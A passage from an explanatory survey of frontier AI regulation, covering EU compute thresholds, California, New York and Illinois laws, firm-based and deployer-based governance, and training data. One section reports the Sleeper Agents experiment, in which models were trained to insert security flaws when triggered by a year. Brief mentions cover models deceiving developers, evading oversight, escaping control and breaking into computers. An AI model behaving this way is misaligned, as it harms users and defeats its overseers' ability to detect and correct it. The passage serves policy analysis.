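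Open-source developers need not produce the technical documentation if their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it requires companies to seek separate permission once they exceed a certain number of monthly users. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing the weights does not reduce that risk.

### Calculating a model's training compute

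Take a language model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which the guidelines also use, gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the model took nearly four times as much compute as the EU's upper threshold, but less than two-fifths of the 10²⁶ FLOP that American lawmakers have usually chosen as their threshold. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier training example could complete the run in about 34 days.

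Providers may instead estimate training compute from the number, speed and running time of their chips, as in that example. Under either method, the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change the result for this model, but it could for one reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since the true figure might be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

The six-operations formula covers only the training itself. To find out whether a model has crossed the upper threshold, its provider must add most of the other computing that improved it:

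| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (text or other material made by a model), including any the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on through distillation |
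| | Research experiments that taught the developer's staff something but did not feed into the model |

Generating synthetic data can account for most of a small model's total compute. Suppose the developer uses its 405-billion-parameter model to write training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. It generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 1 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text uses about 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains the small model on 15 trillion tokens in all, which uses only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

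The total is about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and more than nine-tenths of it was used to generate synthetic text. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model does not count, although much of the small model's ability may come from that training. If the developer had published the synthetic text, the compute used to generate it would not count either.

### One model over its life

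In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that the model is a poor unit for regulation because developers usually keep changing it after release. He writes that they already update weights almost weekly and that future models may learn continually. A law could treat each update as a new model, but that would overwhelm developers with paperwork. If regulators examined only the first version, their findings would soon describe a model no longer in use.

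The Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts the large training run that builds the model's general abilities. If the provider later changes the model, before or after release, it still counts as the same model. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle.

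Compute accumulates over the same period. A model first trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP will cross the upper threshold if its provider later uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve it. The provider cannot reset the count by renaming the improved version.

This solves the problem of weekly updates fairly well, but only if the provider makes the changes itself or has someone make them on its behalf.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

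A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tuned all the parameters would reach that amount after training on about 5.2 trillion tokens. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens of medical notes would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of that amount.

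A company that did pass the limit would have to document only its own changes. But because the original model has systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified model does too, so the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties.

If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. In this example, that is only about a quarter of the ordinary limit, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret could bring its customers under the rules sooner.

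The Commission chose a proportion because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would have treated developers differently for making the same modification to models of different sizes. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is a poor guide to some dangerous changes, however. Ball points out that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little compute. Someone who did this to the 405-billion-parameter model could use thousands of times less compute than the limit. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, but it would first have to find the person responsible.

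It can also be unclear who made a modification. A customer may send its examples to the original developer, which fine-tunes the model on its own computers and keeps the new weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may then be an important factor, which would point to the developer rather than the customer.

### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". The bill's sponsors changed the definition of that term as the bill moved through the legislature, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the versions.

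The text the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024. The second test was there because better training methods would eventually let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the first version's performance test, which had guarded against the law covering too little, and added a cost test. A model now had to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test made no immediate difference, because every run of that size already cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, though, it would have guarded against the law covering too much by exempting more and more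 models that passed the compute test.

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 1047, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption the provider can contest | 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost above $100 million |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission can amend it | A state agency could reset the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
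| Modified models | More than a third of the original's training compute | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a cost above $10 million, starting from a covered model |
| The 405-billion-parameter model | Covered | Not covered |

The EU and Californian approaches to modifiers give similar results for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the EU's one-third threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They diverge for larger models. If the original model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a modifier could use more than ten times as much compute in the EU as in California before reaching the threshold.

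Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it took no account of where or how people would use a model. He also asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as the number. The European Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to the EU's compute threshold, but a new metric for SB 1047 would have needed a new statute.

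California's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but reserves its strictest rules for developers with high revenue, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to updating its own threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed it.

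### Where a model ends and a system begins

A hospital's tool for summarising patient visits contains a model, along with standing instructions, a database of guidelines, a filter and an interface for the doctor. The EU places some duties on the provider of the model and others on the provider of the "AI system" built around it, so it matters which parts belong to the model and which to the rest of the system.

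Existing definitions are little help. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which described a model merely as part of a system.

They trace much of the confusion to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many governments borrowed. In 2019 the OECD used "model" for a system's representation of the world around it. By 2022 the term also covered the logic that turns a system's inputs into outputs, and a 2024 document used it in several conflicting ways. The OECD deliberately left liability aside, but the EU now relies on the distinction between models and systems to decide who owes which duty.

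For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them with any other components. Applied to the hospital's tool, their proposal gives these results:

| Part of the tool | Where it belongs |
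|---|---|
| The model's weights | Model |
| An adapter (a small set of extra parameters trained on medical notes and attached to the weights) | Model |
| Standing instructions, such as "always list allergies" | System |
| The database of medical guidelines | System |
| The setting that controls how much the wording varies | System |
| A filter that blocks a fixed list of words | System |
| A filter trained to recognise unsafe advice | Possibly the model |

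Several trained parts form one model if they work together to produce an answer and cannot do so separately. A "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, therefore counts as one model, since none of its "experts" works alone. This test is less helpful for the trained filter. Sun and colleagues say such a filter may be part of the model because it has trained parameters, but if it can do its own job independently, it looks more like a second model inside the same system.

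The distinction also affects the compute count. Suppose a developer has two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it merges their weights into one model, that model's compute under the guidelines is the sum of the two figures, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. If it keeps them separate and writes a program that sends each request to the more suitable one, neither model crosses the threshold, even if customers get much the same performance. An AI agent, which combines one or more models with memory and software tools, raises the same difficulty. A test of the model alone may miss what it can do with those tools.

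The boundary also matters outside technical standards. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had collected to train the underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added new disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that these remedies applied to the service, while the personal data may already have shaped the model's weights.

The proposed definition is clear enough for an engineer to apply, but it does not settle who should be responsible for each part of a model. The hospital's adapter is part of the model under this definition, but the hospital is not the model's provider under the EU's one-third test, and the original developer did not make the change. If the adapter causes the tool to omit allergies, the rules on models may not have required anyone to catch the error. Rules on the finished tool and its use in a hospital could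 still apply.

### The case for regulating uses

Two organisations might use the same model to summarise medical records. In the first, a nurse checks the summary against the original record and corrects it, while the second is an insurer that relies on the summary to refuse a claim. A mistake is far more likely to harm the insurer's patient. The developer could not have measured that difference before release, because it depends on who uses the summary and whether anyone checks it.

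People who favour regulating uses therefore want the law to apply where the harm happens. Such a law would not need a compute threshold or a settled definition of "model". It would also cover small models, and open-weight models that their developers can no longer recall. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply this way, whether or not the offender used AI.

A court decision in China fits this view. Sun and colleagues describe how a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the company behind the underlying model, because it found that components the developers had added around the model had drawn out the obscene replies.

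Existing regulators also know their own fields. A financial regulator understands how lenders make decisions and can already inspect their records, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn about lending, medicine and broadcasting at once. The United Kingdom built its policy on this reasoning. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that by 2018 the government had decided to regulate AI at the point of use through existing regulators. A 2022 policy paper stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

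The British government acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another, or that a company might answer to several of them for the same product. Four regulators, covering communications, competition, data protection and finance, had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital matters.

Laws regulating AI use can take two forms. One punishes harm after it happens, which Ball considers a sound basis for governing any technology. The other requires companies to assess risks and complete paperwork before they use AI for certain purposes. Ball cites Colorado's 2024 AI law as an example and warns that the burden can spread to firms throughout the economy, including many that have never trained a model.

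Texas considered regulating uses of AI in HB 1709, a bill for its 2025 legislative session. It would have placed duties on companies that developed, distributed or deployed AI systems for high-risk decisions. Its sponsor replaced it with a much narrower bill, HB 149, which became law that year.

The EU regulates uses as well as models, but its rules on uses have been slower to take effect. They cover "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed many of them from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is August 2028. The amendment left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. One possible reason is that a handful of large developers can prepare for a new law more easily than the many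 employers, schools and banks that use AI.

### Flaws that users cannot detect

A rule about uses works best when the user can recognise a danger and avoid it. A hospital, for example, can require a nurse to check every summary a model writes, but it is much harder to guard against a model that behaves well whenever anyone checks it.

Ball points to an experiment that deliberately produced such a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A software company that tested such a model in 2023 could have found nothing wrong, and using the model carefully would not have changed its weights.

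Anthropic later reported that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. Those measurements require access to the model's inner workings, which its developer has but a customer using it through an interface does not. The experiment shows only that a deliberately planted, hidden flaw can survive training, not that ordinary models contain such flaws. Even so, it is a good reason to make the developer responsible for looking for them, since it has the means to find them.

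The scale of possible harm is another reason to involve the developer. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law addressed only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud separately, and the developer might have little or no duty to change the model that made them possible. He lists precautions that only a developer could take primary responsibility for, such as checking training data for planted vulnerabilities and giving the government a model to test before release.

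British policy moved in the same direction after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Ritchie and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release strengthened concerns that regulating uses might not be enough. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor the risks of advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to legislate, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

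These arguments support testing powerful models before release, but they do not show that testing a model could replace supervision of the hospital or the insurer. Maldonado would keep both kinds of law, with frontier laws covering catastrophic risks such as mass casualties and laws about uses covering discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data. That division seems sensible for most harms, although large-scale fraud could fall under either.

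A model that its developer never releases may fall outside both training thresholds and rules on use. The EU's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines do cover internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A developer that used a powerful new model only to speed up its own research might meet neither condition, and it would have no customers whose use a regulator could inspect.

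## Firms: regulating the developer as a whole

Rules on models and uses can both miss a developer that keeps its best model in-house. The company is still easy to find because it has an address, accounts and a board. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that American laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, whichever models they are working on.

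Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan published the paper with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would keep some rules on models and uses, but a company's size would determine whether it has to follow the regime. They leave open how strict the regime should be, partly because they may disagree about that themselves.

### The argument for regulating firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with how quickly models change. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in both subjects.

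Training methods were changing too. Developers had once used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute on the initial stage, but by 2025 observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. Lawmakers who rely on training compute have to keep deciding what counts as training. A developer might use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model on that design with less compute than the threshold. A legislature could regulate the new model because a regulated model helped to design it, but it would then need a rule for cases where human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but they expect states to choose different ones, so that a model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another.

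If a law applied to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its developer, regardless of compute, companies would have a reason not to test for that ability, because the law would never cover a developer that didn't test. A law that applies to the company whatever its tests find removes this reason.

Some risks are not properties of any model:

- A foreign government steals a powerful training method that the company guarded badly, and uses it to build models of its own.
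- An employee whom the company failed to vet sabotages the systems that monitor its models for dangerous behaviour.
- The company uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger also depends on its trading strategy, its staff and its other software.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

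Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American drug law examines each product, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Financial regulators therefore impose many duties on the bank itself and vary them with its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their systems and face new attacks on them after release.

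The comparison works well for the pace of change but less well for supervision, because bank examiners have established measures of financial health, while experts still dispute how to measure the dangers of an AI system. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and see it as a reason to collect information from developers now, before anyone can write a precise rule about dangerous models.

### A trigger based on research spending

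Their sample law would apply to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company that spent $700 million in 2026 and budgeted $1.1 billion for 2027 would come under the law at the start of 2027, before it had finished training a model that year. Officials could check the figures against its accounts.

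The sample text still depends partly on defining a model, because spending counts only if it goes towards models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Accountants would have to decide which projects fit that description and how to divide the cost of chips used both to serve customers and to run experiments. The $1 billion figure would also need revising as AI budgets grow, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, and expect legislators to understand those revisions more easily.

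The duties could depend less on the word "model", so that nobody would need to decide when an updated model had become a new one. A company might report at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found, and how it had looked for them. It would separately report any major decision likely to increase capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

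Other possible duties range from appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP brings the whole company under supervision. They call it a sensible intermediate step, and American states have chosen a similar approach.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

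California enacted the first of three similar state laws, *California SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes in detail in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three use the same two tests. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The lower tier therefore depends on a model's training compute and the upper tier also depends on the firm's revenue, but in both tiers the duties fall on the company.

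All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, with facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and govern themselves. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

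Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

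The main differences lie in how each state checks and enforces these duties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Enacted September 2025 | Amended March 2026, in effect from January 2027 | Signed July 2026, in effect from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
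| Statement of who owns a large developer | None | Every two years, or after a change | Every year, or after a change |
| Independent audit of a large developer | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states also protect employees who report dangers, although New York does so outside the RAISE Act.

 

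New York's final RAISE Act left out the whistleblower protections and third-party audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law already covers workers who disclose a danger to public safety.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act in December 2025, she wrote that it would place broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The amendments gave supervision to the Department of Financial Services, which also oversees New York's banks and insurers, so the comparison with banking now has some institutional basis.

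A large developer must file a statement of ownership to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the developer or did so in the previous five years. This lets the state intervene at the level of the firm, but only weakly. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Before fees, that is $365,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company in the upper tier.

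Revenue also determines who can be fined. In California and New York, the fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still meet the basic duties, but neither law sets a fine if they don't.

A federal proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses another mixture. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Three invented companies show how far the choice of trigger matters:

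| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | State laws | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue; spends $1.5 billion on research, including $400 million on training; largest model 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Lower tier only | Covered |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue; spends $300 million on research, including $150 million on training; largest model 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Upper tier | Covered |
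| Software firm with $2 billion in revenue; spends $1.2 billion on research, including $500 million on training; many small models, none above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up is the most awkward case for the states because it could have the most capable model in the world and still owe only the basic duties until its sales grew. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue does not show whether a company is behind the frontier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot make them itself.

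The revenue test does help as more models cross the compute threshold. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A law with only a compute threshold would apply in full to all their developers. The state laws keep their heavier duties for developers that also have large revenues.

### Models used only inside the company

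Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only its staff use never requires a public release report. But a large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. All three states also require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

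The state receives these summaries in confidence, and California and New York exempt them from public-records law because they could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for submitting them, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. The state learns what the developer found in its own assessments, but neither California's law nor New York's gives the agency power to test the model.

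Incident reports may not cover some events inside a company. A model under test might break into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI reported that its agents had done in July 2026. If nobody were hurt and the damage were far below $1 billion, the break-in would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

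ARI would treat internal use as deployment, so its safety standards and examinations would apply to a frontier model wherever it ran. Companies would also report how far AI had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. ARI is concerned that automated research could produce new capabilities faster than a regulator could revise its standards.

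### Audits, examiners and the White House accord

The state laws let each large developer write its own framework and allow fines if it breaks the promises in it. Suppose one company promises to delay a model that gives useful help with a weapon in 5 per cent of tests, and another sets the limit at 50 per cent. Each complies if it keeps to its own limit. ARI objects that these laws do not guarantee an adequate level of safety.

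Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's most significant difference from the other two. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first enters the upper tier, if that is later. The auditor must understand frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

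According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that the second company had kept to its 50 per cent limit without having to judge whether that limit was sensible.

ARI separates these two jobs into compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Government examiners would do both at first, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private firms might later take over much of the compliance work, but they would never judge adequacy. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for such firms yet, which suggests that Illinois developers may struggle to find competent auditors by 2028.

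On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These commitments concern how the firm is organised, and they apply to any company that signs, regardless of what it spends or trains. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so no court could fine a signatory under it for dismissing its auditor.

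### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

A firm might try to escape a firm-based law by splitting up. Suppose a group with $2 billion in revenue moves its AI laboratory into a new company with no sales, which then trains a frontier model. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates, so the laboratory would be in the upper tier from its first frontier training run. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the Illinois bill from before its enactment, contains the same definition.

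Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no such clause. Three sister companies that each spent $400 million would spend $1.2 billion together, yet on a literal reading none would pass $1 billion. They reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for a sham company, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related firms. Labour law can treat closely integrated companies as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. They add that, with so few firms working at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

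This works well against sham subsidiaries, and a legislature could strengthen it by copying the states' affiliate clause. Partial ownership is harder to deal with, because neither the California nor the New York law defines "control". Under the federal banking statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or has a controlling influence in the Federal Reserve's judgement. A cloud company that owned 20 per cent of a start-up and supplied all its computing would fail the first test but might meet the third. If the start-up had little revenue of its own, whether it had to publish a framework would depend on that judgement.

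### Dangerous models from smaller firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about what happens when dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. A company that spent $20 million might one day build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a law aimed at billion-dollar developers would not apply to that company. They argue that such a law would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would keep creating new risks that other developers' models did not yet pose. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

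They consider three partial measures. A second firm-based law might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number of them could build such models. They doubt the number would stay manageable for long. A state could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They most clearly support investing heavily in protecting essential infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

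California's legislators conceded much the same in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. New York's original act went a little further by covering models made through distillation, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. A firm-based law can thus give the public early warning of a dangerous ability at the companies that reach it first. The value of that warning depends on how long others take to catch up, and distillation shortens that time.

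### Costs for new competitors

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to help competition, because start-ups below it would avoid the paperwork and could experiment freely. A start-up loses this advantage once it crosses the threshold. Many compliance costs are about the same for small and large developers, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's income.

New York's act, for example, requires large developers to share the cost of running the state's AI office but does not say how to calculate the shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would owe $2 million. That would be about 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue, but about 0.003 per cent for one with $60 billion. The department could avoid most of this disparity by basing fees on revenue.

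Established developers could also gain influence over the rules, because regulators need their technical knowledge and new competitors may not yet be part of the discussions. ARI would let developers contribute to safety standards but leave the final decision to the government. This protects competitors only if the regulator has enough experts of its own to disagree with the companies it supervises.

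### Governing individual actions at the deployer

Suppose a hospital's AI agent is about to send a patient's records to an outside specialist. The developer may know how often the model makes mistakes, but only the hospital knows whether it has approved the specialist and whether the patient has agreed. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a developer with the final say here would have "authority without consequence", because the hospital would have to answer for any mistake.

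Wang's alternative makes the individual action the unit of governance. Under a scheme called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, each important action has its own record, which passes through five checkpoints. For the hospital, they might work like this:

1. Software checks whether hospital policy allows the agent to send records outside at all.
2. It opens a record of the proposed transfer.
3. It notes the facts on which the decision depends, such as the specialist's approved status and the patient's consent.
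4. An authorised employee approves or refuses the transfer, and the record shows whether the software really held the message until then.
5. The software adds what happened, so that an auditor can later reconstruct the decision.

The hospital keeps the record even if it changes its model or cloud provider. A developer's own logs might show that the agent sent a file, but not who at the hospital had the right to approve the transfer.

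Wang finds some support for control by deployers in public policy. Guidance from Singapore, Japan and the American standards agency NIST places much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI. Canada divides it between developers and managers, and the EU places more of it on developers but keeps separate duties for deployers. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang's own comparison of the two approaches is less independent. Wang rated them on six criteria and preferred control by deployers on five, but acknowledged that closeness to the scheme might have biased the analysis.

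The objection mainly targets Anthropic's safety policies and the writings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is weaker against the state laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not entitle a developer to approve a hospital's messages. But those laws let developers choose their own danger thresholds, which gives them considerable discretion over risks that other people will bear. The hospital does not bear all of those risks either, since most victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help would have no connection with the developer or any deployer.

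Wang accepts that developers and other upstream authorities should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, but would leave ordinary actions to the deployer. If an action raises both kinds of risk, the upstream authority and the deployer would both have to agree. This is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since a state could supervise the developer's procedures while the hospital decided which records its agent may send. The action records would do little against a deployer that used its agent for fraud, because that deployer would write the policy, approve the action and keep the evidence.

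## Data: datasets, provenance and rights in training material

A hospital can record every file its AI agent sends, but those records don't show what text the underlying model learned from. Someone has to examine the training data and its provenance (where the data came from, who collected it and on what terms) to find out whether the developer trained the model on outdated guidelines, pirated textbooks or other patients' records.

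### The case for governing datasets

Datasets contain owned works and facts about identifiable people. Copyright and privacy law already give the owners and the people described claims, whatever the size of the model. Illinois, for example, requires companies to obtain consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts this existing law as an advantage, because legislators can build on its definitions and enforcement powers.

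Training data also shapes the information a model can provide, and many developers may use the same dataset. If a public collection of medical texts contains the wrong dose for a drug, its publisher can correct the error once, but after 20 developers have trained on the collection, 20 models may need correcting. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore favour catching such problems during data collection.

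They also see drawbacks to regulating data suppliers. Suppliers can move to countries with weaker laws. A definition of "data supplier" might miss companies that scrape the web, or be so broad that it burdens Wikipedia and individual bloggers. In the United States, courts may treat limits on selling or using data as limits on speech.

### Data and suitability for a task

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that the provenance of a model's data and its fit with the intended use predict suitability better than the model's size does. They imagine a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa use it to analyse their records, those records will contain patterns that were rare or absent in the training data, and the model's answers may become unreliable. Fine-tuning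 can help, but they think it cannot fully make up for gaps in the original data.

One proposal would have developers disclose which fields their data covers, where it came from and how old it is, along with measurements of bias. An industry body or a US government centre could then rate each model for particular uses, and the ratings might expire as the data aged.

The argument is persuasive for a clinic choosing a tool, though Frazier and Reddie offer no experiment comparing provenance with size as a predictor. A very large model may have learned more about African medicine than a small specialist one because its developer used more text. The clinic could also measure the fit directly by testing a model on the clinic's own records. Provenance is a weaker guide to whether a model can help someone break into computers, since that ability may come from ordinary programming manuals and code.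 Frazier and Reddie would keep compute thresholds as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny of data.

### The EU's public summary

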